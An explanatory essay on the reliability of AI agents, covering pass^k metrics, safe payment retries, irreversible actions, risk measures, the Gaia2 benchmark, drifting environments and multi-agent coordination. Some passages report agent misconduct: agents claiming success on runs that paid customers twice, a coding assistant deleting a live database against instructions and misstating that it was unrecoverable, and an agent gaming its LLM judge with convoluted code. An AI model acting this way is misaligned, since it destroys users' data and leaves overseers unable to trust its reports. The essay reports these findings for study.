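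If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the usual estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% from the same ten runs. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so estimates with k close to n are unreliable for a single task.

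*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest current results. Its Thinkingbox benchmark has 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or refunding part of an order, and each model ran 20 times on every task. *BizAgentBench* (2026) also tests agents on business tasks, and counts a run as successful only if the agent reached the goal without breaking any rules. *GRADUS* (2026) reports results for slightly older models on *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench.

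| Benchmark | Model | Average success in one run | k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% |
| Thinkingbox | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% |
| Thinkingbox | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% |
| BizAgentBench | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 3 | 40.0% |
| τ²-bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 3 | 82% |
| τ²-bench | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 3 | 76% |

If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every Thinkingbox task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of them. It did so on nearly half, so its failures are concentrated on particular tasks. Kimi-K3 is only 9 points behind on a single run but 30 points behind over 20, because more of its failures are on tasks it can sometimes do. Concentrated failures are easier to manage, because the shop can find the problem tasks in testing and give them to a person.

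As AI models have become more capable, their reliability has improved only modestly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. Newer models were substantially more accurate but little more consistent from run to run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

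### A payment that may have gone through

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 refunds and 500 of its payment calls time out. In 300 of those timeouts (60%), the money has already left the shop's account and only the confirmation was lost. In the other 200, the payment never happened. An agent that blindly retries pays 300 customers twice, which is 3% of all refunds. An agent that never retries leaves 200 customers unpaid. If a double payment costs the shop 100 and leaving an honest customer unpaid costs 300, blind retrying is cheaper, at an average of 60 per timeout compared with 120 for giving up, though both policies are bad.

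An agent can retry a payment safely if it attaches the same unique label, such as "refund for claim 4127", to its first request and to every retry. Programmers call this label an *idempotency key*. The payment service records the labels it has acted on, and when one arrives again, it returns the original result and sends no more money. The agent can then retry until it gets a reply, so the 200 unpaid customers get their money and the other 300 aren't paid twice. The service has to keep the label for as long as the agent might retry, and the agent has to include it from the start, since a label added only to the retry can't identify the original payment.

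Some services don't accept such labels. The agent can then check whether the payment went through before it retries, as Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) propose in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. But the original request may still be on its way, so the agent could see no payment, send a second request, and end up paying twice.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't guarantee that a payment is made exactly once. If the request is lost, any agent that finishes the job must eventually send it again. If the request is instead delayed past that point, the agent has seen exactly the same things by then, so it also sends the payment again and pays twice. Waiting is safe only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

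Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs of simulated office work, which included charging customers, sending emails and releasing software. When an action went through but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in transit, the same models repeated it in 56% of runs. With delays from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking produced the right result only 84% of the time. Letting models use identifiers for every action that was unsafe to repeat cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across the four models compared. When models retried a delayed request with its original identifier, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate.

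An overseer would have missed most of the duplicates, because the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one. When the strongest models had no way to check, they usually asked a human operator, and they made fewer duplicates (13%) than when they could check (28% to 31%).

Letting ordinary software manage the identifiers is safer than letting the model choose them. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid identifier and a useless one. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, retried with the valid identifier in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt labelled the useless one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid identifier every time.

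### Other tool faults

Timeouts are visible, but a tool can also return an old price or an incomplete list with no sign of error. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested five agents with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. The agents rarely crashed, and usually failed by confidently using wrong data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested nine types of fault in 30 tasks with working files, databases and web services. Some agents invented results, and how an agent failed depended more on the type of fault than on the choice of model.

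Studies disagree about how much damage faults do. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20% and found that most models did nearly as well as without them. Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) tested only two open models in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* and found that average scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as the one with 20 billion. The results probably differ partly because many of Iannillo and Owotogbe's faults were permanent, so retrying couldn't help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that Gaia2 gives each tool a random chance of failure. A benchmark that does this therefore measures only part of the problem.

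### Why irreversibility matters more than chance

An agent can recover from a random failure if its effects are reversible. If a tool fails on one call in ten and a retry costs a penny, the randomness hardly matters. But if 0.1% of an agent's actions do permanent damage, the chance of at least one damaging action in 1,000 is 63%. The formula pⁿ usually underestimates an agent's chance of completing n steps because the agent can recover from mistakes, but that doesn't apply when the damage is permanent. An overseer who reviews the agent's work afterwards is also much less useful in that case, because they can't undo the damage.

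An action can have a completely predictable result and still do serious harm. In July 2025, an AI coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a trial by the technology investor Jason Lemkin. Rabanser and colleagues note that it did so despite instructions forbidding it. The result was predictable because a command to delete a database deletes it every time. The assistant then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it by rolling the system back to an earlier version. The deletion was reversible because the environment allowed this, although the agent had misjudged both whether to delete the database and whether it could be restored.

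Li found no sign that agents take more care with permanent actions. After an unclear failure, models repeated irreversible actions, such as sending an email, without checking in 9.6% of cases, against 6.3% for reversible ones. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. A shop therefore shouldn't rely on the agent to notice which actions are permanent. Backups, a delay before deletions take effect, and limits on permitted actions work even if the agent doesn't notice.

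### Harm done while completing the task

An agent can also cause harm while reaching a correct result. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 1,312 tasks in working copies of websites, simulated Android phones and simulated robots. A language model rewrote ordinary tasks to add a risk, such as leaking confidential data. Neither the user nor anyone else had bad intentions. The benchmark scored each run on whether the agent finished the task and whether it caused harm.

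| Setting and agent | Finished safely | Finished with harm | Failed safely | Failed with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, GPT-5 | 9.6% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 60.0% |
| Phone, GPT-4 Turbo | 19.2% | 7.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| Robot planning, GPT-5 | 24.8% | 41.0% | 5.6% | 28.6% |
| Robot arm control, OpenVLA-OFT | 35.2% | 21.7% | 17.8% | 25.4% |

The robot-arm model in the last row completed tasks safely at the highest rate of all 13 agents. GPT-5 finished 66% of the robot-planning tasks, compared with 25% of the website tasks, but it caused harm in 62% of the robot-planning tasks it finished. The agents looked safer on phones mainly because they completed so few tasks there.

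BeSafe-Bench models every outcome as determined by the state and the action, so the harms in its tests don't come from chance. Checking only the end state would have missed many of them. One Qwen model met 74% of the safety conditions that applied at the end of a robot task, but only 9% of those that applied during the task.

The rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that made harm likely, and newer models may do better. GPT-5 also helped write the tasks, judged the results and was one of the agents tested. Every test started from a fresh copy of the environment, so no damage was permanent. The benchmark measures how often agents cause harm, but not how much of that harm a real owner could undo.

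### Limits on harm and the worst cases

Keeping separate scores for success and harm has a mathematical counterpart, the *constrained MDP*. It adds a second quantity, c, to the usual reward, r, and sets a limit, d. The best policy is the one that

maximises E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where E means the average over everything that could happen and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the payment tool doesn't accept identifiers, but a clerk can settle any timed-out refund correctly for 80. Blind retrying costs 60 on average, so an agent that only minimises costs always retries and pays 3% of refunds twice. If the manager limits double payments to 1%, the cheapest policy is to retry a third of the timeouts, chosen at random, and send the rest to the clerk. This raises the average cost per timeout from 60 to 73.33. Random policies are never necessary in an ordinary MDP, but they may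 be in a constrained one.

The manager could instead fine the agent for each double payment. A fine of just over 33 would make the clerk the cheaper choice, but a smaller fine would not change the agent's choice. The manager would have to work out that figure, whereas with the constraint the manager sets the limit directly.

Two policies with the same average loss can still carry different risks. Suppose a shop makes 1,000 refunds a day. Under policy A, it pays 10 customers twice every day. Under policy B, it pays nobody twice on 99% of days and everybody twice on the other 1%. Both policies meet the 1% limit and lose an average of 1,000 a day, but B occasionally loses 100,000 in one day, which might bankrupt the shop.

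*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst share α of cases. For a loss X, it is

CVaR_α(X) = min over z of { z + E[max(X − z, 0)] / α }

The best z is a threshold that losses exceed in at most a share α of cases, and the other term adds the average excess above it. With α at 5%, policy A has a CVaR of 1,000 because it loses 1,000 every day. Under policy B, the worst 5% of days are the 1% that lose 100,000 and another 4% that lose nothing, so the CVaR is 20,000. A shop that minimises CVaR chooses A.

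Choosing α means judging how much the worst cases matter. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and at 1%, policy B's CVaR is 100,000. CVaR also depends on data about rare events. A 90-day trial of policy B has a 40% chance of containing no bad day, in which case B looks perfect.

Published safety scores can hide rare catastrophes, just as averages do. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But their separate safety score multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity, so an agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores the same as one that commits minor violations in 4%. Telling these agents apart requires looking at the rate and the severity separately, which Rabanser and colleagues also report.

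### Exploring when the dangers are unknown

Both methods assume that someone knows which outcomes are harmful and roughly how likely they are. An agent in a new environment may have to find out. Trial and error works well when mistakes do little harm, but an agent can't learn this way to avoid a permanent mistake before it has made one, which is the problem of *safe exploration*.

Suppose the refund agent gets access to 50 undocumented commands, one of which permanently erases the customer records. Trying them all will erase the records, but if the agent tries none, it will never learn which of the other 49 are useful. No strategy avoids this problem without further information, for much the same reason that checking can't rule out double payments. If a harmless command and a fatal one look identical until used, any agent that would try one would also try the other.

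People can provide the extra information, for example as a list of forbidden commands or a record of what employees normally do. It can also come from assumptions about the environment. A warehouse robot's designers might assume that danger increases gradually, so the robot can approach a ramp slowly, measure how much its wheels slip, and turn back while it still can. Such methods start from a set of states that designers know to be safe and add only states from which the agent can return. They fail if the danger is sudden, as with a command that erases everything at once.

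For software, the most practical option is often to let the agent explore a copy of the system. An agent that erases the records in a test system learns something useful and does little lasting harm, because the developer can restore them. But the copy has to behave like the original. If the test system requires confirmation before erasing anything and the live one doesn't, the agent will learn that the command is safe to try.

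## Environments that change while the agent acts

Even an exact copy of a live system becomes outdated once the system changes. At the refund desk, a missing parcel may turn up while the agent is still considering the claim, which changes the state but not the rules. Over several months, the share of false claims may rise. That changes the probabilities, so the policy that was best may no longer be. The agent may also cause change itself, for example by paying so quickly that more people make claims. Tests on old claims can't reveal this, because it only happens after deployment.

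### Events during the agent's thinking time

In a basic MDP, the state stays the same until the agent acts, however long that takes. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous and notes that they include coding and most computer-use tasks. In a real-time environment, the state also changes while the agent reasons, and an action takes effect in whatever state exists by the time the agent produces it.

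Suppose news that matters to a claim arrives at random, once an hour on average. An agent that thinks for t hours then has a 1 − e⁻ᵗ chance of acting on outdated information, which is 1% for 36 seconds of thinking and 15% for ten minutes. The shop can remove most of this risk by having the payment tool reject any payment if the claim's record has changed since the agent read it. The agent then rereads the record and reconsiders. This doesn't help if the agent has a deadline, because reconsidering takes more time.

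### Gaia2: a test with a running clock

In *GAIA2* (2026), Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta tested how well LLM agents perform when time passes while they think. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, calendar, shopping and taxis, which together give the agent 101 tools. It runs on the Agents Research Environments (ARE) platform, which represents everything that happens as a timestamped event. Some events occur at a set time, and others depend on earlier events, as when a friend replies to the agent's message.

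If a model takes a minute to produce its next action, a minute passes on the simulated phone. An agent with nothing to do can call a "wait" tool, which skips the simulation ahead to the next event, so hours of simulated time can take minutes to run. The software adds notifications to the model's context just before each call to the model, so if an email arrives while the agent is reasoning, the agent doesn't find out until it finishes. By default, the agent is notified of changes such as new messages and cancelled taxis, but has to look for others, such as new products in the shop.

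People wrote 800 scenarios, spread over ten simulated phones with different owners and data. Froger and colleagues made two harder versions of 160 of these, one with faulty tools and distracting events and one where other agents control the apps, for a total of 1,120 scenarios. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that each of four models completed, averaged over three runs.

| Split | What the agent must do | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi-K2 |
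|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make a series of changes, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or under | 69.2 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 34.2 |
| Search | Combine facts from several apps | 79.6 | 60.6 | 57.7 | 36.0 |
| Ambiguity | Notice that a request is unclear or impossible, and tell the user | 51.9 | 27.3 | 18.1 | 8.3 |
| Adaptability | Change the plan when, for example, a friend suggests another time | 40.4 | 42.1 | 17.5 | 24.0 |
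| Time | Act at a set moment or promptly after an event | 0.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| Noise | Cope with tool errors and irrelevant events | 35.4 | 31.2 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents that control the apps | 17.9 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Average | | 42.1 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 had the best average score, although it failed every timed task. These tasks last at most five minutes. In one, the agent has to message several colleagues, then order a taxi if nobody has replied after three minutes. When the verifier checks timing, it accepts actions up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

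Froger and colleagues also ran the timed tasks in an "instant" mode, in which thinking takes no simulated time. GPT-5's score rose from 0% in normal mode to 34.4%, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slowness therefore explains the gap between GPT-5's two scores, but not why it still failed about two thirds of the tasks in instant mode.

The same trade-off appears when GPT-5 thinks for longer. It completed 31.9% of the Execution tasks and 5.2% of the timed ones at the minimal thinking setting, 52.7% and 2.3% at the low setting, and 69.2% and 0% at the high setting. A deployer who picks a setting by its score on an ordinary benchmark, where the clock stops while the model thinks, would pick the worst one for timed work. Letting models make several tool calls at once didn't solve the problem. At the low setting, it cut GPT-5's average time on the timed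 tasks by 207 seconds, but the model's score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%.

Claude 4 Sonnet's score on the noisy tasks depended heavily on the amount of noise. It scored 31.2% with none, 35.0% with a little, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest. When other agents controlled the apps, the score depended on the strength of the models on both sides. A team using only Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model from Meta, scored 8.5%, and one using only Claude 4 Sonnet scored 29.3%. The two mixed teams scored 16.2% and 18.3%.

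### How Gaia2 checks an agent's actions

Many benchmarks compare only the final state with the correct one. Gaia2 checks every action that changes the environment against a minimal list of correct actions that a person wrote in advance. The agent can read any amount of information, since reading changes nothing. To make changes, it must use the same tools as the list, the same number of times. Details such as the ID of an email must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text has the right content. The actions can come in any order, as long as each one follows those it depends on.

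This is stricter than checking the result. An agent fails if it puts an appointment in the wrong place, even if it then corrects the mistake. That strictness is useful if mistakes have consequences before the agent fixes them, but an agent also fails if it sends the right message through a different app from the one on the list.

Froger and colleagues compared the verifier with human judgements of 450 runs. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct runs. If those rates hold for GPT-5, its true success rate is about 44%, not 42%. A language model that judged whole runs by itself was much too lenient, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct.

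The verifier had a weakness that appeared only when Froger and colleagues used it to train an agent. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated code, which caused the language-model judge to accept them by mistake. Adding a check on the answers' style stopped this.

### Gaia2 scores since GPT-5

The 42% figure describes models from 2025. GPT-5 was still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* in June 2026, but the leaderboard contained no results submitted after September 2025.

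*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on 128 scenarios from the Execution, Search, Adaptability and Time splits. The best single agent, running Gemini 3 Flash, completed 46.9% of them, close to GPT-5's average of 47.3% on the same four splits. Gemini 3 Flash completed 25% of the timed tasks, against none for GPT-5, but only 50% of the Execution tasks, against 69%. Flash models are built for speed and aren't their developers' strongest, so these results don't show what the best current models can do.

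Feng and colleagues did better with a system in which one model delegates work to others, which can stop midway to ask for new instructions or tools. This system completed 55.5% of the tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini 3 Flash, it completed 37.5% of the timed tasks, the highest score on that split. Each split had only 32 scenarios, so the gap between 25% and 37.5% is four tasks.

Planning everything in advance worked badly. AutoAgents, a system that fixes each agent's role and instructions before work begins, completed none of the Adaptability tasks with any of the three models that Feng and colleagues tried, while a single agent completed between 22% and 38%. This is fairly direct evidence that a way of organising agents that works well in a static environment can do worse than a single agent when the environment changes.

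Froger and colleagues' slides on *GAIA2* describe Execution and Search as "almost already saturated". Feng and colleagues' results support this for Search, where their system reached 91%, but not for Execution, where it reached 59%.

Developers have also begun to train on Gaia2, which makes future scores harder to interpret. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 458 of the 800 scenarios. They put all the scenarios from any one simulated phone in either the training set or the test set, so the model never trained on the data it was later tested on. A developer who trained on all the phones could get a high score from a model that does less well on unfamiliar phones.

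Another approach is to let a model receive new information while it thinks. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) does this with existing models and no further training. In its simplest tests, a model starts on a maths problem or a question about an image, then receives a missing detail or a correction partway through. The models could use this information, but they were less accurate the later it arrived, and some corrections to images came after the model had answered. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) shortens the delay before a model responds by letting it speak while it is still thinking. On maths problems, Qwen3-32B kept nearly all the accuracy it gained from thinking, with much less silence for the listener.

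### Drifting rules and the cost of keeping up

Faster thinking doesn't help an agent whose knowledge is out of date. To describe such cases, a *non-stationary MDP* gives the transition probabilities and rewards a time index, so that Pₜ and rₜ can differ from one step to the next. If they could change without limit, experience would be worthless, so theorists usually assume a bound on the total change, which they call the *variation budget*. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures it between episodes. Written for single steps, it is

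B = Σₜ max over s, a of |rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a)| + Σₜ max over s, a of Σₛ′ |Pₜ₊₁(s′ | s, a) − Pₜ(s′ | s, a)|

The first part adds up the largest change in any reward at each step, and the second does the same for the transition probabilities. Suppose the share of false claims at the refund desk rises from 10% to 50%. After the agent closes a claim, the probability that the next one is false rises by 0.4 and the probability that it is honest falls by 0.4, so B is 0.8, whether the rise happens overnight or in 40 steps of one percentage point. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives this coverage of both sudden and gradual change as the measure's main advantage. If the share switched between 10% and 50% once a week, B would grow by 0.8 a week.

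No single policy is best throughout, so the agent needs a moving standard of comparison. *Dynamic regret*, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, compares the agent with a sequence of policies, each of which is the best one at its moment:

Regret(T) = E[Σₜ (rₜ* − rₜ)]

Here T is the number of steps, rₜ* is the reward from the policy that is best at step t, and rₜ is the reward the agent gets.

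*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a limit on how low this regret can be. It deals with linear bandits, which are decision problems with a single state, where each option's average payoff is a weighted sum of its known features. For a fixed number of features, and ignoring constants, the regret of any learner in the worst case is at least

B^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The proof divides the T steps into blocks of H steps and changes the payoffs at the start of each block. H noisy observations can't reliably reveal a difference smaller than about 1/√H, so the proof uses changes of that size. The learner then loses about 1/√H per step, or T/√H overall. There are T/H blocks, so the total change is about T/H^(3/2). Setting this equal to B gives H = (T/B)^(2/3), and substituting that into T/√H gives a total loss of about B^(1/3)T^(2/3).

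Dividing by T gives an average loss per step of (B/T)^(1/3). If the environment changes at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to T and this loss does not shrink however long the agent runs. Slowing the change to an eighth of its rate halves the loss. In a stationary environment, a good learner's average loss falls towards zero.

An agent can come close to this limit by periodically discarding what it has learned and starting again. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) gives an algorithm for MDPs that does this at intervals proportional to (T/B)^(2/3), the same block length as in the proof. Ignoring constants and the numbers of states and actions, an agent with a million steps should start again every 10,000 steps if B is 1 and every 100 steps if B is 1,000. This requires knowing B in advance, but a second version of the algorithm adapts to an unknown B. For a related problem with no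 states, *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) proves that a learner can match the best possible rate without knowing the budget.

These are worst-case results, and B can be a poor guide to how much a particular change matters. A rise in false claims from 10% to 20% adds 0.2 to B, but the refund agent's best policy is still to pay everyone without checking. The algorithms also rely on the agent seeing its reward after each action. The refund agent doesn't, because when it pays a false claim, the customer keeps the money and nothing else happens.

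### Detecting a rise in false claims

At the refund desk, asking for the carrier's record costs 5, which is worthwhile when half of the claims are false but not when a tenth are. An agent that pays every claim without checking is therefore right while the share of false claims is 10%. Once the share rises to 50%, the agent loses 10 more per claim than one that checks, and it doesn't find out that it should start checking because it never sees the carrier's records.

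In a changing environment, then, a check that is worthless for today's claim can still be valuable for later ones. Suppose the agent checks a random 5% of claims. A "delivered" record appears for 27% of claims at the old rate (90% of the false ones and 20% of the honest ones) and 55% at the new rate. To have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, it needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.27 × 0.73) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.27)]² ≈ 17

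checks. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. At a checking rate of 5%, the agent needs 340 claims to collect 17 records, and the delay costs about 3,400.

The agent could raise the alarm if at least 8 of the 17 records show "delivered". The exact probability of this is 82% at the new rate and 6% at the old one. If the first batch doesn't trigger an alarm after the rise, the next one probably will, so the average delay is a little over 400 claims. But an agent that keeps testing will also raise a false alarm about once every 5,600 claims even if nothing has changed. An alarm should therefore lead to a larger sample before anyone changes the policy, since fifty more records cost only 250.

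Checking more claims shortens the delay but costs more in the meantime. If a rise like this happens once every N claims, checking a share f of them costs 5fN, and waiting for 17 records costs 170/f. The total is lowest when f = √(34/N). The agent should check about 6% of claims if a rise happens once every 10,000 claims, and about 0.6% if it happens once every million.

Small changes are far harder to detect. A rise from 10% to 20% would take about 260 checks to detect, or 5,200 claims. Missing it matters less, though, because the agent should still pay everyone at 20%.

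The sample has to be random. If the agent checks only claims that look suspicious, it can't detect a rise in fraud among claims that look normal, which people who want to cheat will prefer to make. A change in how the carrier records deliveries can also mislead the agent. If drivers start marking parcels as delivered when they load the van, "delivered" will become more common even though fraud hasn't increased. The larger sample should therefore include some evidence that doesn't come from the carrier, such as a call to the customer's neighbour.

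An overseer may notice the problem sooner by checking the total number of claims each month. If the share of false claims rises because there are more of them, while honest claims stay at 900 a month, the total goes from 1,000 to 1,800. An agent that handles each claim in a separate session can't see this increase, but a manager who reads the monthly accounts can.

### Agents much smaller than their world

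An environment can seem to change even if its rules are fixed. Suppose the shop ships from two depots in alternate weeks, and the share of claims that are false is always 10% for one depot and 90% for the other. An agent that has no record of the depot sees an overall rate of 50%. Its best fixed policy is to check every claim and refuse those marked "delivered", at an average cost of 40. An agent that follows the recent rate can pay everyone in the weeks with few false claims, at a cost of 10, and check claims in the other weeks, at a cost of 20. Its average cost is 15, ignoring the time it takes to notice each switch.

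Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* generalises this idea. They argue that, for many real problems, the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent can't store the best fixed solution, even with unlimited data. It should keep adjusting an approximate solution to suit its current circumstances, which researchers call *tracking*. In a talk that the Canadian research institute Amii summarises in *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed*, Javed concluded that methods can fail in a big world even if they work well when a model has more parameters than it needs. He considered algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning more promising.

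*Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an agent that is part of its environment can't hold an exact model of it and think through every course of action, as an agent larger than its environment could. This is because a complete model of the environment would have to include a complete model of the agent.

One objection to the hypothesis is that developers can build a bigger agent. Experiments often artificially limit the agent's memory or size so that the world will be too big for it. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) accept that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to measure, and that they reduce the benefit of scaling up, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning. They instead treat the agent as a program running inside the environment. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid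 of cells with simple rules that can simulate any computer. An agent built from some of the cells is smaller than the whole grid. They prove that such an agent, however large, is in the position of an agent in a POMDP with infinitely many states.

An agent much smaller than its world doesn't always need to keep learning. A thermostat, for example, works well with a fixed rule. Lewandowski and colleagues show that an agent in their setting does worse if it stops learning, but they give it an unusual goal, called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that becomes more complex while staying predictable from the agent's past experience. A shop would instead want an agent to handle refunds correctly and in the same way every day.

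The hypothesis is also hard to test. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) argue that existing benchmarks change in unnatural ways and don't represent a small agent in a big world well. Lewandowski and colleagues' own experiments use a synthetic problem, on which the usual nonlinear deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear ones did better as they grew.

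How much the argument matters in practice for an LLM agent depends on what the agent can look up. It doesn't have to store the world in its parameters, and it can adapt without further training by reading recent records. At the two-depot shop, adding the depot's name to each claim would let a fixed policy reach the same average cost of 15, with no delay after each switch. Tracking is the better choice when nobody knows which fact is missing, or when there are too many missing facts to record.

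### Change that the agent causes

Suppose the shop's human clerks took a week to answer each claim. By then, many late parcels had arrived and the customers had withdrawn their claims. The new agent pays within a minute. Each month it gets the usual 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and another 300 for parcels that turn up a few days later. These 300 customers aren't lying, but the shop also loses 100 on each of them if they keep both the parcel and the money. A test on last year's claims would have predicted monthly losses of 10,000. Actual losses are 40,000, even though the agent hasn't misjudged any claim by the standards of the test.

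In the formal model, the transition probabilities now depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. A designer could restore an ordinary MDP by making customers' habits part of the state, but the agent can't observe those habits directly and would have to infer them. In a milder effect, the rules stay the same but an agent that changes its policy meets different situations. Lewandowski and colleagues' agents create non-stationarity for themselves in this way, because each change of behaviour leads to experiences that their earlier learning didn't cover.

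A gradual launch can reveal such effects before they become expensive. The shop could let the agent handle a random tenth of its customers and compare their claim rate with that of the rest. This works if customers respond only to their own experience. If word spreads that refunds are instant, the other customers may also start to claim more, and the comparison will understate the effect. The cheapest remedy for this shop is probably to make the agent wait a few days before it pays.

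An agent's mistakes also change the environment it works in later. Most benchmarks hide this by restoring the environment after each task. *No Reset* (2026) removes the resets from 255 Gaia2 scenarios, so each one starts with the phone as the agent left it after the previous one. A program and an AI reviewer first looked for scenarios that would conflict even if the agent did everything correctly, so any remaining interference comes from the agent's errors, such as wrongly deleting a contact that it needs three tasks later. For comparison, *No Reset* also runs the agents on the same scenarios separately. But for SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, it restores the code at the start of each task, so bad code from one task can't damage the next.

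Even rare errors can build up quickly when the environment isn't reset between tasks. If an agent leaves a wrong entry in a customer's file on 1% of tasks and nobody corrects it, about 40% of files will contain an error after 50 tasks each. A benchmark that starts every task with a clean file would measure the 1% error rate accurately but miss that the agent increasingly bases its decisions on its own mistakes.

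Few published measurements cover agents that run for weeks or months, and short tests are a weak substitute. Gaia2's timed scenarios last five minutes, and even a long sequence of them includes only changes that its writers planned or the agent caused. Over several months, the shop may also switch carriers, rewrite its refund rules or replace the model behind the agent. The random checks need to continue for as long as the agent runs, and the shop needs to work out a new normal rate after each such change.

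## Working with people and other agents

Some of the other actors at the refund desk share the agent's goal. An honest customer, for example, wants the shop to settle the claim correctly. Even a partner like this makes the environment harder to act in, because each has to guess what the other knows and will do next in order to act well. The customer knows whether the parcel came but not what the carrier's record shows, while the agent can read the record but didn't see whether the parcel came.

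### The Dec-POMDP

For agents numbered 1 to n, a Dec-POMDP (short for decentralised POMDP) consists of:

- S, the set of states
- Aᵢ, the set of actions open to agent i
- P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), the probability of moving to state s′ when the agents take these actions in state s
- R(s, a₁, …, aₙ), a single reward for the whole team
- Ωᵢ, the set of observations agent i can receive
- O(o₁, …, oₙ | s′, a₁, …, aₙ), the probability that the agents receive these observations
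- γ, the discount factor

Each agent has a policy for choosing actions based only on what it has seen and done. The problem is to find the policies that together give the highest expected total reward. With only one agent, this is an ordinary POMDP.

An agent acting alone in a POMDP needs to remember only its belief about the state. An agent with partners also needs probabilities for what they have observed, because their observations affect what they do next, and the partners need the same for the agent's observations. Finding the best policies therefore takes far more computation. If the agents could share every observation instantly and without penalty, they could act as one agent in a POMDP, but real messages take time and omit information.

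### Acting against one's own best guess

Suppose the shop splits the refund agent in two. The message agent reads only what the customer wrote, and the delivery agent reads only the carrier's data. The shop refuses a claim only if both agents flag it. As before, 100 of every 1,000 claims are false, paying a false claim costs 100, and refusing an honest one costs 300. Each agent sees a warning sign in 60% of false claims and 10% of honest ones, and the two signs are independent within each kind of claim.

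An agent that sees its warning sign should still think the claim is probably honest. The sign appears in 60 false claims and 90 honest ones, so the chance that the claim is false is 40%. If the agent were deciding alone, it should pay, because paying costs 40 on average and refusing costs 180. But if both agents reason this way, neither flags a claim, and the shop loses 10,000 on the 100 false claims.

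The best joint plan is for each agent to flag every claim in which it sees a warning sign, even though it thinks such a claim is probably honest. Both signs appear in 36 false claims and 9 honest ones, so a claim that both agents flag is 80% likely to be false. The shop loses 2,700 on the 9 honest customers it refuses and 6,400 on the 64 false claims it still pays, for a total of 9,100. No plan loses less, even if the agents pool their information.

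The plan works because a flag changes the outcome only when the other agent has also flagged the claim. Each agent should therefore decide as if its partner had seen a warning sign too. But this reasoning relies on knowing the partner's policy. Suppose the delivery agent flags everything because it assumes the message agent will make the real decision. The message agent's flags now decide every case, and the shop refuses 60 false claims and 90 honest ones. Its losses rise to 31,000, more than three times what it would lose by paying everyone. The message agent can't detect the problem from the messages it reads.

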